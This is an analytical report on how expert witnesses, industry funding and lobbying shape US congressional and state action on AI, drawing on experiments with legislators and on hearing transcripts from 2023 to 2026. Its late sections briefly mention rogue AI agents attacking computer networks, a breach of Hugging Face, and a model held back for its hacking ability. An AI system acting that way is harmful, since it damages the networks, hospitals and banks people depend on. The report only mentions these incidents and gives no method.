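British disclosure rules apply mainly to the people who run an inquiry. Members of both Houses of Parliament and specialist advisers must declare their relevant interests. Witnesses don't have a standard funding form, so the committee has to ask them about their funding. A professor with a grant from an AI developer can give evidence without mentioning it if nobody asks.

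Witness disclosure does not cover influence on aides. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies such as Google, Nvidia and Dell. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. House aides must report such trips separately, but the trips would not appear in the hearing record.

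### Disclosure, exclusion or in-house advisers

The easiest remedy is to extend the House form to cover private money and have the Senate adopt it. Witnesses could list their recent employers, their largest research funders, the main donors to the institution that employs them, and any shares they hold in companies affected by the hearing. Joseph Sandler, a lawyer quoted by the Investigative Reporting Workshop, thinks disclosure matters even when money has not shaped an expert's views, because Congress is treating the advice as neutral.

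Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. A committee chair who already agrees with a witness may not care who funds that witness. Disclosure would still help other members and journalists ask better questions. It should apply only above a minimum amount, because so many AI researchers have some tie to the industry that a complete list would make the important ties hard to find. Disclosure would also work poorly for money that passes through accounts like those Horizon's donors used, unless the recipient had to identify the original donor.

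Excluding people with a stake, as the European Commission does with company staff on its Scientific Panel, is too strict for hearings because committees would lose useful information. Mundie defended the Senate fellowships by saying that good policy requires talking to people "who actually are doing the stuff", and he had a point. One of Wei's interviewees remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company.

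Excluding everyone with a research grant would rule out even more experts. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who turned down Google's money, told EUobserver that industry funding is nearly impossible to avoid in AI research. Another of Wei's interviewees once asked a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

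It makes more sense for the rule to depend on the job. A company's witness speaks in public under the company's name, and other witnesses can respond. An aide who drafts a bill works in private, and opponents may never learn what the aide advised. People with a stake in a bill should therefore be free to testify about it but not to draft it. Congress does nearly the opposite when it questions witnesses about their funding but lets outside funders pay for aides. Stretton's rule would fix that, but it would also bar most Horizon fellows from working on AI, the subject many offices want their help with.

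The remaining advisers are those Congress pays itself. When Travis Moore was a congressional aide, he had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company. Doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, a fellowship programme that no longer takes corporate money.

The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is small by federal standards. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, much of it on subjects other than AI.

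An in-house adviser on the public payroll could tell a member of Congress which facts to demand from company witnesses and which answers to distrust. Congress would still need those witnesses, and it cannot match the salaries and shares that developers offer. Britain has exempted its AI Security Institute from normal civil service pay limits to attract such people, but they may not stay long. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry will be eager to hire whoever writes the first AI rules.

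Members can hire AI specialists without waiting for a new office. In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow for his staff. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is*, reported that no other House member appeared to have hired someone to work only on AI. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. Paying the fellows it already has may be the quickest way for Congress to get specialists without outside funders.

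## Experiments and measurements of how legislators respond to experts

Who pays an expert matters less if experts cannot change what legislators do. Hearings are a poor test of this because committees choose their own witnesses and members often arrive with their minds made up. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators hear from an expert. One large experiment of this kind was about AI, but it measured attention, and the experiments that measured legislators' positions were about other subjects.

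### Emails about AI to 7,300 offices

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel Schiff, who also ran the Twitter study, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

The emails came in six versions, combining three approaches with two themes. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Within each approach, some emails stressed economic and international competition and others stressed ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

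All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. According to Schiff and Schiff's summary, an office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The ethical theme was as effective as the economic one among both Republicans and Democrats. Schiff and Schiff had expected neither result, because people who work on AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise.

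These are relative increases, and the summary does not give the control group's rate of engagement. The table shows what the increases would mean at three invented control-group rates, assuming each approach went to about 2,430 offices, a third of the total.

| If this share of control offices engaged | Control offices engaged | Extra offices with expert information | Extra offices with stories |
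|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 14 | 17 |
| 5% | 122 | 34 | 41 |
| 10% | 243 | 68 | 83 |

At the middle rate, stories would have won over seven more offices than expert information, and chance could easily produce a gap of 15 or 20. The 34 extra offices for expert information would have a margin of error of about 32 either way. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a story or a fact sheet gets more attention than an organisation's description of itself, but it doesn't show whether stories or fact sheets get more.

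For comparison, researchers sent five science emails to about 3,000 state legislators in the summer of 2020. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that 46 per cent of the legislators opened none of them. Clicking a link takes more interest than opening an email, so few offices probably engaged with the AI emails.

A click also doesn't show who was interested or what they thought. An aide may have clicked without telling the legislator, and a legislator may have read about Williams's arrest and still voted against restricting facial recognition. Part of the effect may come from the links themselves, since a story is more tempting to open than a think tank's home page.

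The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when many legislators had heard little about AI. Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law engaged more, which suggests that an introductory email would be less welcome now that states have considered thousands of AI bills. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see this as a dilemma because the legislatures that most need outside information are the least able to absorb it.

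### When stories backfire

Experiments on subjects other than AI suggest that legislators respond differently to a sender's own story than to someone else's. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes trials of emails to legislators about substance use. Legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. When the sender told someone else's story, legislators opened, clicked and replied less often.

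The AI emails with stories did well even though Robert Williams's story was also someone else's. The results may differ because of the subject, or because the substance use emails with a story were compared with emails that still offered useful information. Both results are relevant to hearings, where a witness like Marcus often retells what happened to people who are not present.

Messages that attract legislators' attention can also reduce their support, a loss that click counts don't measure. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

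Legislators also differ in which facts they respond to. In a trial of emails about child maltreatment, researchers gave some state legislators local figures on its economic cost and put "economic impact" in the subject line. According to *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022), Democrats opened those emails more often, while Republicans did not. Schiff and Schiff found no such party difference in 2021, possibly because the parties had not yet taken sides on AI.

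### Do officials accept evidence they dislike?

Nathan Lee tested whether evidence changes officials' opinions. Psychologists have often found that people accept facts that suit their side and resist the rest. Politicians might resist more than other people because they have public positions to defend, or less because a mistake could harm the people they represent.

For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), Lee surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. The sources of these findings include economists on rent control and the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, on genetically engineered crops. Lee chose the debates so that some findings would please Republicans and trouble Democrats, while others would do the reverse.

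Lee compared officials who saw a finding with officials who did not, and also compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing it. In both comparisons, officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

In the before-and-after comparison, an official who has just read an expert finding can guess what the researcher hopes to see. Comparing separate groups reduces that problem, so it helps that the two methods agree. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and called it "nearly perfectly replicable". The rerun rules out most calculation errors, but it used the original answers, so it does not show that new officials would respond the same way. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment in which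 strong evidence also shifted the attitudes of American local officials.

The result applies best to the parts of AI policy where researchers mostly agree, such as whether facial recognition makes mistakes, because the officials in Lee's study saw a settled finding that nobody present disputed. It applies much less to catastrophic risk. When Schumer asked his guests for their p(doom), their answers varied widely, so a legislator willing to follow the experts would still have to decide which ones to follow.

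### Fifteen minutes with a staffer

Adam Zelizer measured what legislators did in public. As a doctoral student, he wanted to start a caucus, an informal group of legislators with a shared interest, to see how it influenced policy. The state legislature he had in mind, in the American South, already had a veterans' caucus. Its members let him work for them as an unpaid intern, he told Grossmann (2022) in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*.

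In 2015 Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills about veterans, including one to stop officer training courses from using up a student's scholarship. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that he randomly chose four of the bills for each of 76 members of the lower house, about three-quarters of the chamber. Each member got about 15 minutes of conversation and a one-page research report on each assigned bill, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. Zelizer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

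This gave him 304 member-bill pairs in which the member had a briefing on the bill and 912 in which the member did not. The outcome was whether the member cosponsored the bill, which means publicly signing on as a supporter. Members cosponsored 8.1 per cent of the bills when they had no briefing and 13.5 per cent when they had one, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6).

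That amounts to about 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every 19 bills explained. Since each meeting covered four bills, Zelizer gained roughly one cosponsor for every five members he met. This is a good result for a 15-minute meeting, although cosponsoring a bill takes a member much less effort than getting it passed.

Members seem to have learned something from the briefings, rather than just being reminded that the bills existed. A reminder should have made less difference to bills that reached the floor, where everyone would hear about them anyway, but the effect was nearly the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the others (5.2 points).

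One bill had a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Members whom Zelizer had briefed on the bill were less likely to support it, even after the correction. His percentages work out to 16 of the 21 briefed members voting for it, compared with 51 of the other 55. Zelizer warns against reading much into one bill singled out afterwards. Still, the result suggests that members were not just trying to please the person who briefed them.

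The briefings worked mainly on members who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Among members with an average record of doing so, 10.7 per cent cosponsored after a briefing and 5.1 per cent without one. Among those who rarely supported the sponsor, a briefing made little difference. The briefings therefore widened the gap between a bill's natural supporters and everyone else. This finding is less secure than the main one because members' past support for the sponsor was not randomly assigned, but it suggests that a good briefing on AI may not bring opponents together.

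Conditions in that legislature also favoured the briefings, because members were short of information and nobody was contradicting Zelizer. Members had little staff, and none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs, after which the typical house member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. A state legislator considering an AI bill in 2026, by contrast, is likely to hear from several companies and campaign groups that disagree. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would move US senators on an issue as prominent as health insurance.

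### The same facts from a lobbyist

The next year Zelizer returned to test whether it mattered who gave the briefing. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), some members heard about veterans' bills from a legislative staffer, and others heard the same information from a disabled veteran who had once interned there and now campaigned on veterans' issues. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, while the veteran's had no measurable effect.

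Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments, each covering about 200 legislators, in a northern state with longer sessions and better-paid members. In the first two, a college's lobbyist asked all the legislators to tweet their support for two education programmes, but sent each legislator facts about only one, chosen at random. In the third, the president of a trade association emailed facts and a similar request to a randomly chosen group and did not contact the rest. None of the three found a significant effect. The third was a weak test of persuasion because nobody in either group tweeted.

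Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. That would help the case for giving Congress its own AI advisers, but the direct comparison between a staffer and a lobbyist is weaker evidence than it appears. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) puts the staffer's effect in the second year at 4.4 points, with a standard error of 3.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 12 points. The lobbyist's effect was 0.7 points, with a standard error almost as large as the staffer's, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The evidence that staff briefings work comes mostly from the first year, when there was no lobbyist to compare them with.

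Where a meeting takes place may matter as much as who is providing the information. Camp and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which lobbying legislators' aides did change the legislators' public positions, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner instead of meeting at the capitol. If the same is true for AI, companies had good reason to want congressional aides to visit them in Austin.

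### How a briefing spreads

Most members of that southern house shared a suite with one or two colleagues, and their assistants sat together in the outer room. Zelizer used this arrangement to test whether a briefing also affected legislators who had not received it. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019), he estimated the effect on an officemate at 80 per cent of the effect on the legislator who was briefed. He told Grossmann in 2022 that it was about 60 per cent. The officemates followed a few weeks later, so they may have noticed their colleague's position and copied it. With either figure, counting only the legislators briefed would miss much of an expert's influence.

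Christian Fong found something similar in Congress by studying members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills then voted with that member on the committee's subjects about four more times per session. They already agreed 73 per cent of the time, so this removed a fair share of their remaining disagreements. A witness who convinces a few respected committee members may therefore influence colleagues who never attend a hearing on AI. Zelizer expects less copying on prominent or disputed issues, where members know more and have stronger views.

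### Questions and speeches

Experiments show how legislators respond when a researcher briefs them privately, but at a hearing members may use the same researcher for a political performance. In *Scientists in Congress* (2026), Ban, Park and You study how members question witnesses from universities and think tanks. They extend their witness data to 2022 and analyse hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018.

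They use two measures. The first is *grandstanding*, which Ju Yeon Park had earlier trained a computer program to recognise in members' statements. Roll Call describes it as political theatre, such as attacking the other party, praising one's own, grilling a witness or announcing a position, rather than asking for information. For example, a member would be grandstanding if they told a professor that the other party's AI bill would hand the future to China, but not if they asked how often a model failed a safety test.

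The second measure, *analytical engagement*, concerns how far members deal with the substance of an issue. It is presumably related to Ban and colleagues' counts of witnesses' analytical words. Members can score low on both measures, such as by asking a witness to repeat a point, so less grandstanding does not always mean a better discussion.

Members of both parties grandstand more when they question researchers than when they question other witnesses. They do it most with witnesses from think tanks and at hearings on polarised issues. Republicans grandstand more than Democrats and engage less analytically, especially with university scholars. Members whose constituents have less education also tend to grandstand more with researchers.

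Members have electoral reasons to grandstand. Park found that members who grandstand more in one Congress than in the previous one tend to gain vote share. A member who spends three of their five minutes for questions on a speech has little time left to learn anything, but the speech may help them politically.

The findings describe what members do but cannot show why. Committees may invite think-tank witnesses especially to hearings they want to use for political messaging. Republicans may also face more researchers chosen by Democrats, and vice versa. A measure that counts hostile questioning as grandstanding may also penalise useful questions, such as sharply asking a professor about an undisclosed grant from an AI company.

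### As AI becomes a partisan issue

The transcripts end before Congress began its current run of AI hearings. If AI becomes as polarised as older issues, the pattern suggests that legislators will make more speeches to researchers and ask them fewer real questions, and that think-tank analysts will be affected most. That would be a problem for AI safety and AI governance, where many specialists work at think tanks or small institutes. An invitation to testify would then be a weaker sign that the committee wanted to learn from them.

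Early state laws on AI seemed to have support from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, ask whether that will last, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and four case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four possible "partisan triggers" that could divide legislators over a new issue. The survey covers less than 2 per cent of state legislators, and those who responded are probably more interested in AI than most. They submitted the article in January 2025, so the survey is also older than the publication date suggests.

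Positions on AI do not yet divide clearly by party. Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on rogue AI with Kokotajlo and Paul Ohm, and five members from both parties want a new technology office for Congress. A measure based on party alone would not have predicted either development.

Another of Zelizer's experiments suggests that group discussion could limit partisanship. Members normally gave less support to bills from the other party, even when the sponsor's voting record was close to their own. After the caucus discussed a bill as a group, support for it grew most among members of the opposite party, and the partisan penalty almost disappeared. One-to-one briefings had helped members follow their existing leanings, so discussing the evidence with opponents present may work better than hearing it alone. The evidence comes mainly from cosponsorship because most bills that reached a vote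 passed easily.

Some state legislators now discuss AI mostly within their own party. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private chat, "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democrats from across the country share and adapt bill language and exchange information about industry lobbying. Meanwhile, political groups that want lighter regulation were spending record amounts against state candidates who backed tougher rules. If legislators copy one another as Zelizer's officemates did, an expert who persuades one member of the chat could quickly reach Democrats in many states, but would have to reach Republicans some other way.

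## How testimony shows up in legislators' words and bills

Zelizer could measure the effect of his briefings because members were randomly assigned to receive them. Senators aren't randomly assigned to AI hearings, so anyone studying whether a witness changed a senator's mind has to rely on transcripts, press releases and bills.

### What would show influence

To show convincingly that testimony changed a legislator's mind, a researcher needs the testimony, dated records of the legislator's differing views before and after it, and some reason to rule out other causes. Suppose a senator dismisses the danger of rogue AI, hears a witness describe it, and proposes a law to prevent it a week later. The testimony seems to have influenced the senator, but if an AI system also hacked a hospital that week, the attack could explain the change instead. It would help to know whether similar senators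 who missed the hearing also changed their minds.

Most members have left no such record, and many had said little about AI before their first hearing on it. Private meetings can affect even an early statement. Blumenthal mentioned in May 2023 that OpenAI and IBM had already met privately with senators, so the opinions he brought to the hearing may have come partly from those companies. A senator's later statements are also ambiguous, since people repeat a witness's phrase out of politeness or because it suits an argument they were already making.

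The main rival explanation is that legislators select experts who already agree with them. Bernie Sanders, for example, chose the speakers for a private briefing on 16 September 2026, but by then he already supported restricting AI. Curi described him on 9 September as the senator behind legislation to pause AI development, and two days later Solender quoted him as saying that a bill to "ban superintelligence altogether" was coming soon. He and Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence a week after the briefing.

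The bill was also too elaborate to have been written in one week. According to the Associated Press, it defines superintelligence, pauses work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, and sets prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Sanders is very unlikely to have got his position from the briefing. It may have affected the colleagues he invited, but no public list shows who came, so nobody can compare what they said before and after.

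### Three ideas that senators shared with companies

Leach's study of Blumenthal's six hearings is the most detailed attempt to find witnesses' ideas in senators' remarks. Leach went through 15 hours of recordings, grouped passages of one to six lines by theme, and found three ideas that company witnesses often voiced and senators repeated. The first two were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop its development. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is the belief that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and has to stay ahead of China's.

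Leach also found that senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not do so. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

If senators were taking up the industry's ideas, the industry should have voiced them first. The table shows who spoke first in one pair of Leach's examples on each theme.

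| Idea | Company witness | Senator | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great benefits | Altman, May 2023: tools may one day help cure cancer | Blumenthal, July 2023: uses include curing cancer | Blumenthal, who had also mentioned curing cancer in May, before Altman spoke |
| Inevitability | William Dally of Nvidia, September 2023: the genie is out of the bottle | Cory Booker, May 2023: the genie will not go back in | Booker, by four months |
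| National rivalry | Dally, September 2023: preserve the US lead | Chris Coons, May 2023: China wants AI to reinforce Communist Party values | Coons, by four months |

Altman, a different company witness, spoke about national rivalry before Coons did. He said in the May hearing that "US leadership is critical" if powerful AI is to reflect democratic values. But Hawley had mentioned China before Altman spoke.

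Leach also quotes Dick Durbin's remark that AI's potential is "enormous" as an echo of the industry. In Hendrix's transcript, Durbin says this before any witness has testified, and he goes on to call the danger profound too. He may have picked up the optimism from companies earlier, but not from that day's testimony. In one case, a witness seems to have picked up a senator's phrase. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and a few minutes later Altman said it could be "a printing press moment".

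Blumenthal's remarks give Leach some support. In his opening remarks in May, he spoke of the "promises" of curing cancer and modelling the climate. By July he was presenting these as uses and said AI would help stop climate change, which is closer to what Altman had said. The shift is small, and the remark was offhand. But Blumenthal simplified bad news too. At the July hearing he summed up three different forecasts as agreement that superhuman AI might be just a couple of years away, so senators may drop the caveats from whatever they hear, whoever says it.

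Academics also promoted AI's benefits. Leach treats Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth $14 quadrillion as a sign of how widely the industry's belief in them had spread, but Russell had signed the letter asking for a pause and was explaining why companies would keep developing AI.

The method cannot settle whether the hearings shaped legislators' language. Leach coded the statements alone and by hand, and gives typical examples without counting how often each group voiced each idea. The coding also concentrated on "industry-dominated framings", so it was likely to find them. Most importantly, the study has no earlier baseline, and members of Congress were worrying about Chinese technology long before ChatGPT. Counting the same phrases in floor speeches from 2018 to 2022, and in the speeches of senators outside the subcommittee, would show whether the hearings added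 anything.

Some passages can also be read another way. In July Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcers. Leach reads this as a belief that AI development is inevitable, and says that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider rules to slow it down. But Blumenthal could equally have been predicting what companies do when there are no rules, and about six weeks later he proposed requiring them to have a licence.

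Leach argues separately that AI models copy their training material and cannot know or learn anything. Later results contradict this claim, as AI systems have solved problems that no human had solved. The findings about who said what do not depend on the claim, but the later results weaken Leach's case for treating the senators' optimism as a misunderstanding, because some hopes that sounded like hype in 2023 now look more reasonable.

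### The licensing agency

Bills are better evidence of testimony's influence than phrases are, because a senator has to decide what to put in a bill. Before any witness spoke on 16 May 2023, Blumenthal said he wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also suggested scorecards, limits on the most dangerous uses, and liability for harm. He did not mention licences or a new agency.

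Altman then suggested licensing and testing for models above a certain level of capability, and Gary Marcus told Durbin that AI probably needed its own cabinet-level organisation. Lindsey Graham combined the two ideas, saying he wanted an agency that could both issue and revoke AI licences. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission. Soon afterwards Altman included Graham's addition in his own proposal, telling John Kennedy that he would form an agency that licensed the most capable systems "and can take that license away", as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

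The law firm Pillsbury lists Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch as the senators who supported an AI agency that day, but not Blumenthal or Hawley. Towards the end of the hearing, Hawley said agencies are usually captured by the companies they are supposed to watch, and asked why Congress should not just let people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would outmanoeuvre any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

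Less than four months later, the two men released a joint framework for AI legislation. Its first point was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, lists the other four as legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Blumenthal had already raised much of this in his opening remarks in May, so licensing was the clearest addition.

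This is the closest the AI hearings come to a proper before-and-after case. Selection explains it less well than it explains Sanders's bill, because both authors had voiced doubts about an agency after hearing Altman and Marcus propose one. They changed their minds between May and September, and expert advice is a likely cause.

It is much harder to tell whose advice mattered. Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Russell had testified to the same subcommittee in July. CSET's executive director had told a House committee in June that a new agency might be needed "to license AI software", and a RAND analyst had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 aides in April. Graham had also been working on the idea, and in July he and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill for a commission to license the largest online platforms. When this many people recommend the same thing, a transcript cannot show whose advice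 had an effect.

The licensing plan never became law. Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. A year later, the entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the plan as proposed and not enacted. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of serious incidents.

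The two senators ended up focusing on testing, which Blumenthal had asked for before any witness spoke, although at that point he wanted the companies to do it. Their main proposal left out the idea they had probably taken from experts. A stricter version of that idea reappeared in the bill from Sanders and Casar, which would require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system. That bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

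### The $32 billion figure

A number is easier to trace to its source than an idea, because two people are unlikely to arrive at the same number independently. Halfway through his second Insight Forum, on 24 October 2023, Chuck Schumer stepped out and told reporters that the government needed to spend at least $32 billion on AI research. Axios reported that he credited the participants with the figure and called their near-unanimity "really revelatory", because those who agreed included some very conservative people.

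The $32 billion figure was at least two years old. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended in its final report of March 2021 raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to that amount a year by 2026. Its former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, was a guest at the forum. FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023) quotes him as wanting more money for research and warning that the government could not usefully spend it all at once. It is unknown whether he brought up the $32 billion.

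The commission's figure was an annual sum for all non-defence AI research. In the corridor, as FedScoop quotes him, Schumer applied the whole amount to the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power and data for academics, and gave no period. A federal task force had estimated the cost of that project at $2.6 billion over six years. Schumer and his three colleagues gave the figure correctly in their May 2024 roadmap for AI policy, where they asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI and credited the commission by name. Leach found that senators dropped qualifications in speech, and this case suggests that they or their staff may restore them in writing.

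The path from an advisory body to a Senate document is clear, but there is little sign that anyone changed their mind. Schumer had been promoting large increases in research funding since at least 2020. The forum gave him a precise figure and evidence that conservatives could accept it, both useful in arguing for funding he already wanted.

Max Tegmark told Axios that nobody wanted to talk about superintelligence when he brought it up that day, and that another participant named him and said they should not discuss it. Schumer was more open to the subject afterwards. He told reporters that the guests disagreed about how worrying the danger was, but that with a risk so severe, "we can't take the risk."

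The roadmap was only a recommendation to other senators, and Congress did not provide the money. Congress funded the government in 2025 mostly by carrying over the previous year's spending. The $32 billion is more than three times the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research.

### Blumenthal, Hawley and Sanders over time

Blumenthal's public view of catastrophic risk changed quickly in 2023. In May he called the loss of jobs his biggest nightmare, and thought Altman's old warning about humanity's survival might be about jobs too. Ten weeks later, after listening to Amodei, Bengio and Russell, he was talking about how superhuman AI was approaching. Their testimony may have changed his view, but so may a public statement that hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed at the end of May, which put the risk of extinction from AI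 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Blumenthal almost certainly knew about the statement.

By September 2026 Blumenthal and Hawley were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their testing bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their letter, in which they wrote that attacks by rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do to computer networks. The reason they gave for urgency was a series of events rather than a witness's testimony. Blumenthal had not given up his older worry about jobs either. The incidents that the bill would have the Energy Department assess include both loss of control and "a significant erosion" of healthy labour markets.

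In May 2023 Hawley said that nobody in the room knew whether AI would be like the printing press or the atom bomb, and he asked mostly about elections and systems that compete for people's attention. In September 2026 he worried that AI agents might shut down a bank or a hospital emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him as calling such agents "a product" whose makers should answer for the harm.

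His remedy has changed much less than the danger he describes. In 2023 he wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, legal accountability was the second point of his framework with Blumenthal, and his new plan is a law on liability for reckless design. Experts and incidents seem to have given him new reasons for a remedy he already supported. Party loyalty cannot explain why he has kept to it, because President Trump and most Republicans want less regulation.

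Sanders had been holding events on AI for months before the September briefing. His event with Geoffrey Hinton in November 2025 produced at least one headline about unemployment, while his panel in April 2026 was about the threat AI poses to humanity. By August he had proposed a pause, and by September a permanent ban. If experts persuaded him, they did so over those months rather than in one afternoon. He may also have sought them out because he was already growing more alarmed, and the dates fit either explanation.

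### What else moved Congress in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that July prompted questions from senators of both parties, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill the year before, so the attack cannot be why they wrote it, but it helps explain why they thought they could get a vote.

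Company announcements had a similar effect. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The Office of Rep. Min reports that many members arrived anxious about Anthropic's recent decision to restrict its Mythos model, which the company said was good enough at hacking to endanger banks and government agencies. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, offered some reassurance, telling them, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but also urged the government to fund AI safety research.

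Warnings from insiders seem to have moved more members, and faster, than any hearing on record. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after four months, giving up shares in the company, several people still working there publicly agreed with him. Solender counted dozens of members who called for urgent action within days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. These experts changed what legislators said by posting on X, without an invitation from any committee.

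Their bosses were also asking for rules. The Associated Press notes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all recently called for more government oversight of AI. Their support removes an excuse for doing nothing, and Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, made that argument when he told Solender that everyone wanted regulation, "including the industry". Durbin had also been struck by the industry's calls for regulation in 2023, but Congress passed no general AI safety law in the next three years.

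Other members heard the warnings and drew the opposite conclusion. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called the whole issue a "hoax".

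Public opinion is harder to connect to catastrophic risk. In a poll cited by the Associated Press, 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier, but that concern is about data centres rather than losing control of AI. Elections were approaching, however, and politicians who might run for president in 2028 were rushing out plans to regulate AI. Others competing for the same voters have a reason to talk about AI whether or not an expert has persuaded them.

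Lobbying is the cause researchers can observe least. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the 30 September hearing. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks on a bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. If a company's wording appears in a bill after meetings like these, an outsider who has only the hearing transcripts may credit it to the wrong person.

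The September hearing offers a rough comparison, since all the senators had the same five witnesses. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, returned to the need to compete with China. Ashley Moody, also a Republican, asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and Andy Kim said voluntary promises were not enough, a day after AI executives had signed a set of them at the White House. Most of the senators seem to have taken from the testimony what suited their existing positions, much as Zelizer's briefings worked best on members who already leaned towards a bill's sponsor.

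Hawley had announced his liability bill the day before, so the witnesses cannot have given him the idea, though they could still affect the details. His proposal would make developers liable for reckless design, which a victim would have to prove. Paul Ohm, the law professor on the panel, recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. If Hawley's bill moved from recklessness to strict liability, Ohm's testimony would be a good explanation, because dated records would show Hawley's position before and after it.
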